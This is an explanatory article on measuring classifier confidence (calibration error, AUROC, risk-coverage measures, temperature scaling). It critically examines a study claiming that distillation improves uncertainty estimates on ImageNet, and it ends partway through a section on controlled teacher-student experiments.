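# Does distillation give image classifiers better uncertainty estimates than ordinary training, larger pretraining sets or adversarial training?

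## The four ways of training and the measures of confidence

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Along with the class, the network outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A hospital could let a classifier handle the scans on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a radiologist. This works only if answers given with high confidence are usually correct, and networks of similar overall accuracy can differ a good deal in this respect.

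Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, improved confidence estimates more than pretraining on a larger dataset or adversarial training did. To judge that conclusion, a reader has to know what each method involves and how the improvement was measured, because the field has several measures of confidence that do not always agree.

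### From logits to confidence

A classifier for $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the softmax probability of that class. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the confidence is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67.

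Other functions of the logits can also measure confidence, such as the gap between the two largest. Cattelan and Silva (2023) list half a dozen in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. They also give the reason for starting from the largest softmax probability: if the softmax outputs equalled the true class probabilities, no other score would be better for deciding which predictions to trust. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that they do. Whether 67 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.67 are correct depends on how the network learned to produce its logits.

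### Four training regimes

A classifier's training regime consists of the data, the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), the targets the network is trained to match, the random crops and other changes made to the images, and the schedule.

Vanilla training uses only the target dataset. Each image has a one-hot label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the true class $y$. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training images. The loss approaches zero only as $p_y$ approaches 1, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

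Distillation first trains a teacher network, then trains a student network to match the teacher's output probabilities, usually together with the true labels. For a photograph of a husky, the teacher might give 0.70 to husky, 0.25 to malamute and almost nothing to teapot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that the method is appealing because high probabilities on several classes suggest that the image lies near a boundary between them, which a one-hot label cannot show. But most teachers put nearly all the probability on one class, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean softened the teacher's probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student on a weighted average of two losses, one for the soft targets and one for the true labels. The teacher is often larger than the student, but the two can be the same size.

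Pretraining on a larger dataset adds images but doesn't change the training targets. The network first trains on a dataset such as ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 14 million images in about 21,000 categories. Its developers then replace the output layer with one for 1,000 classes and train the network further on ImageNet-1k. This second stage, called fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights. Both stages can use ordinary labels and the ordinary loss.

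Adversarial training changes the images themselves. For each training image $x$ the procedure searches for a small alteration $\delta$, often too faint for a person to notice, that raises the loss. It then trains the network on the altered image with the original label. In its standard form the method looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

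where $L$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ the network and $\varepsilon$ the largest alteration allowed. The original aim was to make classifiers resist deliberately doctored inputs, and better confidence was no part of it. The name covers a family of recipes. They differ in the size of $\varepsilon$, in whether unaltered images stay in the mix, and in whether the alterations target the network in training or some other network.

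Comparing any of these methods with ordinary training requires matched pairs of models that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ only in the method being tested. Otherwise, the effects of other differences between the models could be mistaken for effects of the method.

### Calibration error and ranking

Guo and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

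$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No finite test set allows a direct check, because almost every prediction has a confidence value of its own. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. With 15 bins of equal width, the number that both Guo and colleagues and Galil and colleagues use, the expected calibration error is

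$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{15} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of the bin's images that the network classifies correctly, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A lower ECE is better. For most of the datasets and networks that Guo and colleagues tested, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points.

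Binning can hide large errors. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Using ten bins, they found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only about 2 points for confidences between 0.9 and 1. But only half of the predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right. Most of the network's confidences were within a few hundredths of 1, where they matched accuracy well, and these dominated the bin's average. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can also cancel each other out. These problems matter when comparing two classifiers whose ECEs differ by a few thousandths.

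AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the values of the confidences and looks only at their order. Draw one wrong prediction and one right prediction at random. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{confidence of the wrong one} < \text{confidence of the right one}\big)$$

with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every correct prediction stands above every error, and 0.5 is what random confidences would give. For a sense of scale, Galil and colleagues report that people rating their confidence in their own answers tend to land between 0.6 and 0.75 in psychology experiments. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark paper on language models, spells out the consequence of looking only at order: any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so badly calibrated scores can still earn a high value. Halve every confidence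 a classifier gives and you ruin its calibration without moving its AUROC at all.

### Two imaginary classifiers

Galil and colleagues show the difference between the two properties with a made-up example in which two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction, right or wrong, a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives every correct prediction a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4.

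All of model A's predictions fall in one bin, with accuracy 0.95 and average confidence 0.95:

$$\text{ECE}_A = 1 \times |0.95 - 0.95| = 0$$

Model B fills two bins. The one at 0.6 holds 40% of the predictions, all of them right, and the one at 0.4 holds the other 60%, all of them wrong:

$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.4 \times |1 - 0.6| + 0.6 \times |0 - 0.4| = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$$

So model A's calibration is perfect and model B's is very poor, but B has the better AUROC. Every pairing of a right and a wrong prediction from A is a tie in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than random numbers would get. B always gives right predictions a confidence of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so its AUROC is 1.

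An investor who can skip some shares would want model B, because they could buy only when its confidence is 0.6 and never lose, while one who has to bet on every share would want model A.

In practice, Model B's fault is easy to fix, because a lookup table that replaces 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 makes its calibration perfect. No lookup table can fix Model A's fault, because its confidences are all identical and relabelling them can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

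### Answering only some of the images

The investor who sits out is practising selective prediction, in which a classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold $t$ and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{images answered}}{\text{all images}}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{images answered}}$$

Raising $t$ lowers coverage and normally lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Galil and colleagues show one for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network's error rate is about 5% when it answers all images and about 0.5% when it answers only the 80% with the highest confidence.

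A user with a fixed standard to meet needs only one point on that curve. Coverage at a required accuracy $a$ is the largest share of images that the classifier can answer while keeping to the standard:

$$C(a) = \max_t \big\{ \text{coverage}(t) : 1 - \text{selective risk}(t) \ge a \big\}$$

If the required accuracy is 99%, model A's coverage is zero, because no threshold can raise its accuracy above 95%. Model B's coverage is 0.4.

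For a single number that needs no fixed standard, researchers often take the area under the whole curve, the AURC:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \text{selective risk}(c) \, dc$$

where $c$ is coverage. Lower is better. Model A's curve is flat at 5%, which gives an area of 0.05. Model B's risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.4. Beyond that point every additional answer is wrong, so the risk at coverage $c$ is $(c - 0.4)/c$, and the area is

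$$\int_{0.4}^{1} \Big(1 - \frac{0.4}{c}\Big) dc = 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.23$$

Model A, whose confidence is useless for picking out errors, beats model B, whose confidence picks them out perfectly, by a wide margin. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12 for model B, which does not follow from the integral, but model A wins on either figure.)

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, provide the algebra behind this. They prove that AURC is an error rate in which each error carries a weight:

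$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[ w \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{wrong}) \big], \qquad w = -\ln(1 - G)$$

$G$ is the share of all predictions whose confidence is no higher than that of the given prediction. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of about 0.1, an error at the 50th percentile 0.7, and an error at the 99th percentile 4.6. The weights average 1 over all predictions, so AURC equals the error rate when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

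A good ranking puts the errors near the bottom, where their weights are small, but they still add to the AURC. With an error rate of $e$, a perfect ranking gives the lowest possible AURC, $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. For a 60% error rate this minimum is 0.23, which model B already reaches. For a 5% error rate it is 0.0013. When two classifiers differ greatly in accuracy, the gap between their AURCs may therefore be a poor guide to how their confidence estimates compare.

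Some researchers report excess AURC, which is a model's AURC minus the lowest value possible at its accuracy, but this measure still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues show this with two models, one 20% accurate and the other 80%, that each assign the same confidence to all their predictions. Neither model can rank its predictions, yet the excess AURC is about 0.32 for the less accurate model and 0.18 for the other.

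### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC has the opposite weakness because it does not take accuracy into account. Ding and colleagues constructed an example to show the problem this can cause. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, and selected the correct predictions with the lowest confidence. They then counted some of these as errors without changing any of the confidence values.

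| Correct answers turned into errors | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

Turning the network's 300 least confident correct predictions into mistakes raises AUROC by more than four points. A correct prediction with very low confidence ranks below many of the network's mistakes, and each such pair lowers AUROC. Turning that prediction into a mistake removes those pairs, and the new mistake ranks below all the remaining correct predictions, as it should. But the altered network makes at least as many errors as the original at every confidence threshold.

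Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) saw the same danger in everyday research in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A new confidence method that damages the underlying classifier may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC. Both groups recommended AURC instead.

Galil and colleagues rejected the criticism. They replied that a real network would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence after changing its answer, since with softmax scores that would take a very precise shift in the logits. They also argued that if enough low-confidence answers were made wrong, AUROC would reach 1 and the network would resemble model B, whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. They consider this a real improvement. They also found no sign of the effect in their 523 classifiers, where the rank correlation between AUROC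 and accuracy was 0.03 and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

The argument from the spoiled network that reaches an AUROC of 1 does not work. Wherever that network answers without error, the original network at the same threshold gives the same answers on the same images, so the spoiling does not help the user. Ding and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but the evidence from real classifiers is a better reply. A correlation of 0.03 means that low accuracy does not generally go with high AUROC. It could still do so within a particular pair of models, which matters because training regimes are compared in pairs.

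AURC, for its part, is a poor refuge. Galil and colleagues point to EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, which has better accuracy and a better AURC than a vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM. No threshold brings the convolutional network above 95% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the transformer exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half the images. (The defect turned out to be curable: Cattelan and Silva removed it by rescaling the network's logits.)

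Some members of Jaeger's group later turned against AURC too. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the heavy weight it puts on confident errors. In one CIFAR-10 comparison AURC favoured the method with both the lower accuracy and the lower AUROC. A handful of confident errors decided the matter, and the images behind them were ambiguous or wrongly labelled to begin with. As a replacement they propose the area under a "generalized" risk-coverage curve, which counts wrong answers as a share of all images and not just of those answered. It works out as

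$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

where acc is accuracy and lower is better. Model A scores 0.025 and model B 0.18. Putting the published figures for Ding's DenseNet into the formula gives 0.0039 before the spoiling and 0.0043 after 300 spoiled answers, so this measure moves in the right direction.

The formula is useful even to someone who never reports AUGRC, because it shows that AUGRC falls whenever AUROC or accuracy rises and the other stays the same. If a distilled student has a higher AUROC than its ordinarily trained counterpart and is at least as accurate, it also has a better (lower) AUGRC, and Ding's objection doesn't apply. If its AUROC is higher but its accuracy is lower, the objection applies and the reader needs to see both numbers. When two models are equally accurate, there is little to dispute,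 because Ding and colleagues prove that a model whose receiver operating characteristic curve lies entirely above another's also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

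The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images that the network has not trained on, without changing the network's weights. The earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.67 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ they become 1, 0.5 and 0, with exponentials 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, and the confidence drops to 2.72 / 5.37 = 0.51. The confidence falls towards $1/K$ as $T$ grows without limit and rises towards 1 as $T$ shrinks towards zero.

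Because $T$ is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always preserves the predictions. They also prove that a higher temperature increases the uncertainty of the output in a very general sense, including its entropy, the usual measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Distillation uses the same operation to soften the targets during the student's training, whereas temperature scaling adjusts a classifier after training.

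With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change AUROC. It keeps the classes in order within each image, but AUROC depends on how confidences are ordered between images. Suppose one image has logits 2, 1 and −5, so that a single rival class is close behind, and another has logits 2, 0 and 0, with two weaker rivals. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, but at $T = 2$ they are 0.61 and 0.58, so their ranking reverses. A temperature fitted for calibration can therefore also alter the ranking, for better or worse, and Galil and colleagues observed this in real classifiers.

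No single temperature would correct model B's confidence, which needs to go up on its right answers and down on its wrong ones, because changing the temperature raises or lowers both together.

### One phrase, two questions

In a paper, "better-calibrated uncertainty" may mean that the confidences are closer to the true success rates, or that they better separate right answers from wrong ones. The planning software in a self-driving car needs accurate probabilities because it has to act on every frame. A firm cleaning up a large set of labels needs good separation, so that people can check the cases where the classifier abstains.

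Ding and colleagues show that a classifier that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is useless for selection. They also prove that a score can be perfect for both calibration and selection only if it is 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one, which would require the classifier to detect each of its own mistakes with certainty. For any other score, an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other, so a distilled student could have a better ECE than its vanilla counterpart but a worse AUROC.

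## The comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers

For the study behind the claim about distillation, Galil and colleagues downloaded 523 classifiers that other groups had already trained on ImageNet and measured how good each one's confidence estimates were. The classifiers came from two public libraries: timm (version 0.4.12), a large collection of image models that Ross Wightman maintains, and torchvision (version 0.10), which belongs to the PyTorch software for neural networks. Downloading made the scale possible, since few university groups could afford to train hundreds of ImageNet networks. But the three researchers could not control how the networks were trained, and they could compare only models that the developers had chosen to publish.

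The comparison used the largest softmax probability as each network's confidence, because this is the most widely used score and had performed well against alternatives in earlier work. The test images were ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 labelled photographs for each of the 1,000 classes. The 523 classifiers had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Half of the classifiers therefore scored between 0.85 and 0.88, so a method that reliably added 0.01 would move a mid-ranked network above many others.

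### What went into the pairs

Galil and colleagues looked for matched pairs among the downloaded models and sorted the training methods under four headings.

| Heading | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Training in the style of DeiT; pruning with the unpruned network as teacher; an ImageNet-21k pretraining method that includes distillation |
| Adversarial training | Two published recipes |
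| Larger-data pretraining | Plain pretraining on ImageNet-21k, for EfficientNet-V2, ResMLP and DeiT III networks |
| Weakly or semi-supervised training | Extra images with unreliable labels, such as Instagram photographs, or with no labels at all |

The distillation category covers several different methods. DeiT is a recipe for training vision transformers, networks that split an image into square patches and combine information across them, and its distilled version adds a teacher. Pruning removes parts of a trained network to reduce the computation it needs, then trains what remains. In the variant that Galil and colleagues examined, the original network serves as the teacher for the pruned copy. The ImageNet-21k method, by Tal Ridnik and colleagues, uses a teacher during pretraining on the larger dataset.

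Only the DeiT-style pairs come close to comparing two models that differ in only one respect. A pruned network differs from its original in size as well as training. A network from Ridnik's group was trained on a dataset about ten times as large as its vanilla counterpart's. Galil and colleagues argue that the extra images are unlikely to explain the large gains from Ridnik's method, because plain pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved ECE slightly and lowered AUROC in their other pairs. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because those pairs involve different architectures and a different way of pretraining.

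The line between the distillation and semi-supervised groups is also unclear. Two of the methods listed as semi-supervised use a teacher. One of them, Noisy Student, trains a network on labelled images, uses it to label a much larger unlabelled set and then trains a student on the result. That is distillation on a broad definition, and moving it would change both groups. The study defines its distillation group as training that involves distillation "in any form", so a method's group depends partly on what its inventors called it.

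### Students, teachers and pruned networks

Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and its median gain was the largest of any technique in the comparison, but some students ranked their predictions worse than their vanilla counterparts did. Galil and colleagues report that distillation also almost always improved ECE, again with the largest median improvement. They show the changes as box plots, with one marker for each pair and the number of pairs in the legend, and give the details of each pair in interactive charts in the supplement. The text states which median was highest but gives neither the medians nor the spreads, so readers need the plots to see the size of the effect.

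Surprisingly, students did well on both measures even when their teachers did much worse on both. If students simply copied their teachers' confidence values, a badly calibrated teacher should produce a badly calibrated student, so copying can't fully explain the result. But student and teacher often have different architectures, and a student could beat a poor teacher just because it belongs to a better architecture family. The students also beat their vanilla counterparts, and the two results together show that a weak teacher can help.

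The result was weaker for pruned networks. When the teacher was the network's own unpruned original, distillation tended to improve only one of the two measures. Galil and colleagues conclude that a different model is generally a better teacher. This result does not fit well with their paper's opening summary, where they write that distillation improves uncertainty estimation "evaluated by any metric". Ding and colleagues' objection to AUROC also applies to the pruned pairs, since pruning usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

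Galil and colleagues also tested networks that were pruned without distillation and found no improvement. They take this as a sign that the teacher, not the pruning, produced the gain in networks that were both pruned and distilled. The check would be stronger if both groups had been pruned the same way. The undistilled networks came from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's "lottery ticket" procedure, which deletes individual weights, but the distilled ones came from a method that removes whole channels. The distilled networks also learned from the inner layers of their originals, whereas in the usual form of distillation a student matches the teacher's softened class probabilities.

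Galil and colleagues don't explain why distillation helps so much. In their closing remarks, they call this perhaps the most interesting question their work leaves open.

### The best classifiers mostly had no teacher

The study's most striking results came from vision transformers and have little to do with distillation. Galil and colleagues found that one vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on ImageNet when it answered only the 47% of images on which it was most confident, and 95% accuracy when it answered 80%. No other type of classifier could answer more than 30% of the images with 99% accuracy. A large transformer, ViT-L/16-384, had the highest AROUC, 88.5 on a scale of 100. One of the smallest, ViT-T/16, had an ECE of 0.0054, about half a percentage point. Vision transformers outperformed the other classifiers at every model size, so their advantage does not come simply from size.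 EfficientNet-V2 and another convolutional family, GENet, did worst.

Only some vision transformers performed this well. They came from four training recipes, three of which use no teacher: the original by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a refinement of it by Andreas Steiner and colleagues, and one without pretraining by Xiangning Chen and colleagues. The fourth is Ridnik's method. Transformers trained with the DeiT, DeiT III and torchvision recipes performed worse, despite having the same basic architecture. The distilled DeiT networks also performed worse than the best transformers. A teacher may improve a given recipe, but switching to a different recipe without a teacher can improve confidence estimates more.

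Galil and colleagues compare about two dozen settings across seven training recipes, three that gave excellent results and four that did not, to find what the good ones have in common. They rule out pretraining, partly because Chen's networks rank their predictions extremely well without it. They also rule out the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, because the same one appears in good and bad recipes. They consider elaborate image augmentation an unlikely cause, since two of the good recipes use none. The remaining candidate is the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update. All three good recipes use 4,096 and the others use 2,048 or fewer, but the researchers doubt that a factor of two could matter so much.

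The table from Galil and colleagues contains two possible explanations besides batch size. All three good recipes use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and none of the four weaker recipes does. All four weaker recipes use CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes the two labels in proportion, and none of the good ones does. Galil and colleagues correctly reason that advanced augmentation cannot be what makes the good recipes good, but CutMix could still make the others worse. Seven recipes are too few to show that either setting is responsible, because with two dozen settings to choose from, a few will probably line up with the results by luck.

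An earlier version of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), covered 484 classifiers and credited the vision transformer architecture itself, calling it "by far the most superior". It treated the DeiT networks as a separate family from the vision transformers, although they have essentially the same architecture. The 2023 paper covered 39 more models, grouped the DeiT networks with the other transformers from less successful training recipes, and limited the claim to a subset of transformers with a particular kind of training. The conclusion about distillation still held. But the revision shows that a survey of published models can easily mistake the effect of a recipe for the effect of an architecture, and could as easily make similar mistakes in other directions.

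### Correlations that change sign

Across all 523 classifiers, ECE, like AUROC, is nearly uncorrelated with accuracy, and its correlation with the number of parameters is also near zero. This contradicts the earlier and much smaller study by Guo and colleagues, which found that calibration worsened as networks grew.

These averages combine model families in which the relations are strong but run in opposite directions. Galil and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models and run from −1 to 1, for each family separately. Among 31 vision transformers from the successful recipes, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.84. Among 15 EfficientNet-V2 networks it is −0.70, so the more accurate of these networks tend to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The relation between AUROC and ECE also varies by family. In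 the whole sample, a better AUROC tends to go with a better ECE, but among the undistilled networks of the XCiT family, a transformer design that Alaaeldin Ali and colleagues introduced, a better AUROC tends to go with a worse ECE.

The study's most quoted example of distillation's effect also comes from XCiT. Among undistilled XCiT networks, larger ones rank their predictions worse (the correlation between size and AUROC is −0.79), while among distilled ones, larger networks rank them somewhat better (0.35). Galil and colleagues' figures allow the same comparison for three other groups, and for calibration as well as ranking. In the table below, a positive number means that larger networks do better. PiT is another transformer design, and ResMLP is built from simple layers without the attention mechanism of transformers.

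| Family | Models (undistilled, distilled) | Size and ranking, undistilled | Size and ranking, distilled | Size and calibration, undistilled | Size and calibration, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28, 28 | −0.79 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| PiT | 4, 4 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResMLP | 5, 4 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Vision transformers from the weaker recipes | 26, 4 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.41 | −0.77 |

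In every row, the relation between size and ranking is more favourable with distillation, and the relation between size and calibration is less favourable. Each larger PiT network is better calibrated than the one below it when trained without a teacher, but worse calibrated when trained with one. If the four sizes are the same in both groups, the improvement in ECE from distillation must shrink at every step up in size. It may turn negative for the largest network, though the correlations are not enough to tell. Distillation could therefore improve calibration for the median pair but not for the large models that people most want to deploy.

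The XCiT contrast has a flaw, because the distilled networks vary in input size, meaning the resolution of the images they accept, while the undistilled ones all seem to share one size. Galil and colleagues list correlations between input size and AUROC. The correlation is 0.51 for distilled XCiT networks, so those with larger inputs tend to have a higher AUROC. For undistilled ones the table has a dash, as it should if their input size doesn't vary.

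Mixing resolutions could affect AUROC's correlation with accuracy more than its correlation with size. If each size of distilled network appears once at every resolution, resolution is unrelated to size, so it can add noise but cannot create a correlation between size and AUROC. Networks with larger inputs are usually more accurate, however, so the larger images may explain some of the change in the correlation with accuracy, from −0.68 without distillation to 0.60 with it. PiT and ResMLP provide a check because neither mixes resolutions in either group, and their correlations between size and ranking move in the same direction as XCiT's. But these samples are tiny, and four networks fall into perfect order by chance once in 24 times.

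### Images from classes the network never learned

In ordinary use, a classifier will receive images of objects that belong to none of its classes. It has to label them anyway, and the label will be wrong, so the best possible result is low confidence. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on this problem and again compared training methods with matched pairs.

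The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-21k. The researchers removed the classes that are also in ImageNet-1k and those that overlap with them. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is an ImageNet-1k class, and "pool table" because photographs of pool balls usually include one. They kept classes that only look similar, such as the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch. Every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

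They then built a separate test for each network. They measured how difficult each unfamiliar class was by averaging the network's confidence over 150 images. A higher average meant a harder class, because a network should not be confident about unfamiliar objects. They sorted the classes by difficulty and took groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at eleven levels, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). They used another 50 images of each class for the test. AUROC here is the probability that an image from an unfamiliar class gets lower confidence than an image from a familiar one. At level 10, nearly all networks did little better than chance.

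Distillation gave the largest average improvement at most difficulty levels above 3. At levels 3 and below, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more. Adversarial training made no real difference. In the earlier version, which compared 484 models, distillation helped most at all levels, so the result at the easier levels depended on which models were available.

This test adds only limited support to the case for distillation, partly because networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k have already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes, with their labels, before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. In their 2022 paper, Galil and colleagues wrote that they had expected this exposure to hurt and were surprised that it helped at the lower levels. Whether the exposure helps or hurts, the comparison between distillation and pretraining is uneven because only pretraining gives networks access to the test classes.

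The other limitation is that students are often more accurate than the same networks without a teacher, so some of their advantage in spotting unfamiliar classes may simply come with the higher accuracy. Accuracy and performance on unfamiliar classes correlate at between 0.60 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. The higher accuracy is less of a concern for ordinary test images, where accuracy and AUROC are almost unrelated in the sample as a whole.

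The two networks in a pair are also tested on different classes, because each test is based on what that network finds hard. Galil and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair at the hardest level. They reason that if network A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's, then A would do at least as well on B's classes, which are by definition no harder for A than its own. The reverse argument applies at the easiest level. Both arguments assume that ordering classes by difficulty also orders them by AUROC, which is only approximately true because difficulty depends on average confidence, while AUROC depends on the whole spread of confidences. Neither argument applies to the nine levels in between, where the results compare how two networks perform on classes that each finds, say, moderately hard.

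### What downloaded pairs can and cannot control

Matching distilled networks with undistilled ones removes the most obvious source of error in the survey. If Galil and colleagues had compared the average distilled network with the average undistilled one, they would largely have been comparing recent transformers with older convolutional networks. The networks in each pair have the same architecture and, as far as the published descriptions show, the same training schedule and augmentation. Using published models also helps, because their developers generally tuned them for accuracy and gave little thought to AUROC, so nobody had selected the distilled versions for their confidence estimates.

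But the two networks in a pair may differ in more than distillation. Developers who add a teacher may also train for longer or adjust other settings to suit, and DeiT-style distillation usually gives the student an additional output that its counterpart lacks. A researcher training both networks would hold these things fixed, but one who downloads them can only read the documentation and leave out pairs that look poorly matched.

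The claim that distillation helps more than pretraining or adversarial training is also hard to assess, because the medians come from different sets of networks. Most of the families with distilled versions are transformers such as XCiT and PiT, while the pretraining pairs come from EfficientNet-V2, ResMLP and DeiT III. ResMLP appears in both groups but contributes only a handful of models. The difference matters because the correlations by family suggest that families respond differently to training, with some factors linked to better confidence estimates in one family and worse estimates in another. Distillation's larger median might therefore mean that it is the better method, or that the networks people chose to distil had more room to improve. Separating these explanations would require applying every method to the same architectures.

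The pairs are also not independent. XCiT has several times as many distilled and undistilled models as PiT or ResMLP, so it probably supplies a large share of the pairs. All of its networks come from one research group, which used one code base and one distillation method. If that group's recipe for training without distillation produced poor confidence estimates, every XCiT pair would show a gain from distillation. A dozen such pairs are something like one experiment repeated at a dozen model sizes, so a box plot with a separate marker for each pair makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. CaiT and LeViT, two other transformer families in the study, cannot contribute a proper pair because the study's breakdown by family includes only their distilled models.

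The results vary randomly with the choice of test images and between training runs, and the study deals well with only the first. For a network with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard formula gives a sampling error of about 0.002, or a fifth of a point, on the 50,000 test images. Training a network twice from different random starting weights also produces different confidences, but developers usually publish only one run. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a gain of half a point in a single pair exceeds the difference between two runs of the same recipe. Consistent gains over many pairs make luck a poor explanation for the general trend, but luck could still explain the smaller differences between methods.

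Readers can check much of this with a script that Galil published as *Benchmarking the uncertainty estimation performance of ImageNet classifiers*. It calculates AUROC, ECE, AURC and coverage at a required accuracy for any classifier in timm, with and without temperature scaling. Readers could recompute the median gain by counting each family once instead of each pair, or by leaving out the pruned networks and Ridnik's. Separating the teacher's effect from that of the rest of the recipe would require new training runs.

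## Controlled experiments on teachers and students

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of Galil and colleagues' downloaded pairs by training the same student with and without a teacher. Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so most of this work uses small datasets, most often CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. In some experiments distillation cuts the student's calibration error by more than half, and in others it increases the error. Much of this difference comes from how confident the teacher is and how the student's loss uses the teacher's probabilities.

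### The target and the gradient

Write $v$ for the teacher's logits, $z$ for the student's, $p$ for the student's softmax probabilities and $y$ for the one-hot label. The teacher's softened probabilities are $q = \text{softmax}(v/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, use the loss

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\sum_k y_k \log p_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

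The mixing weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which is vanilla training, to 1, which ignores the true labels. Adding the two sums gives an ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target:

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\, q, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

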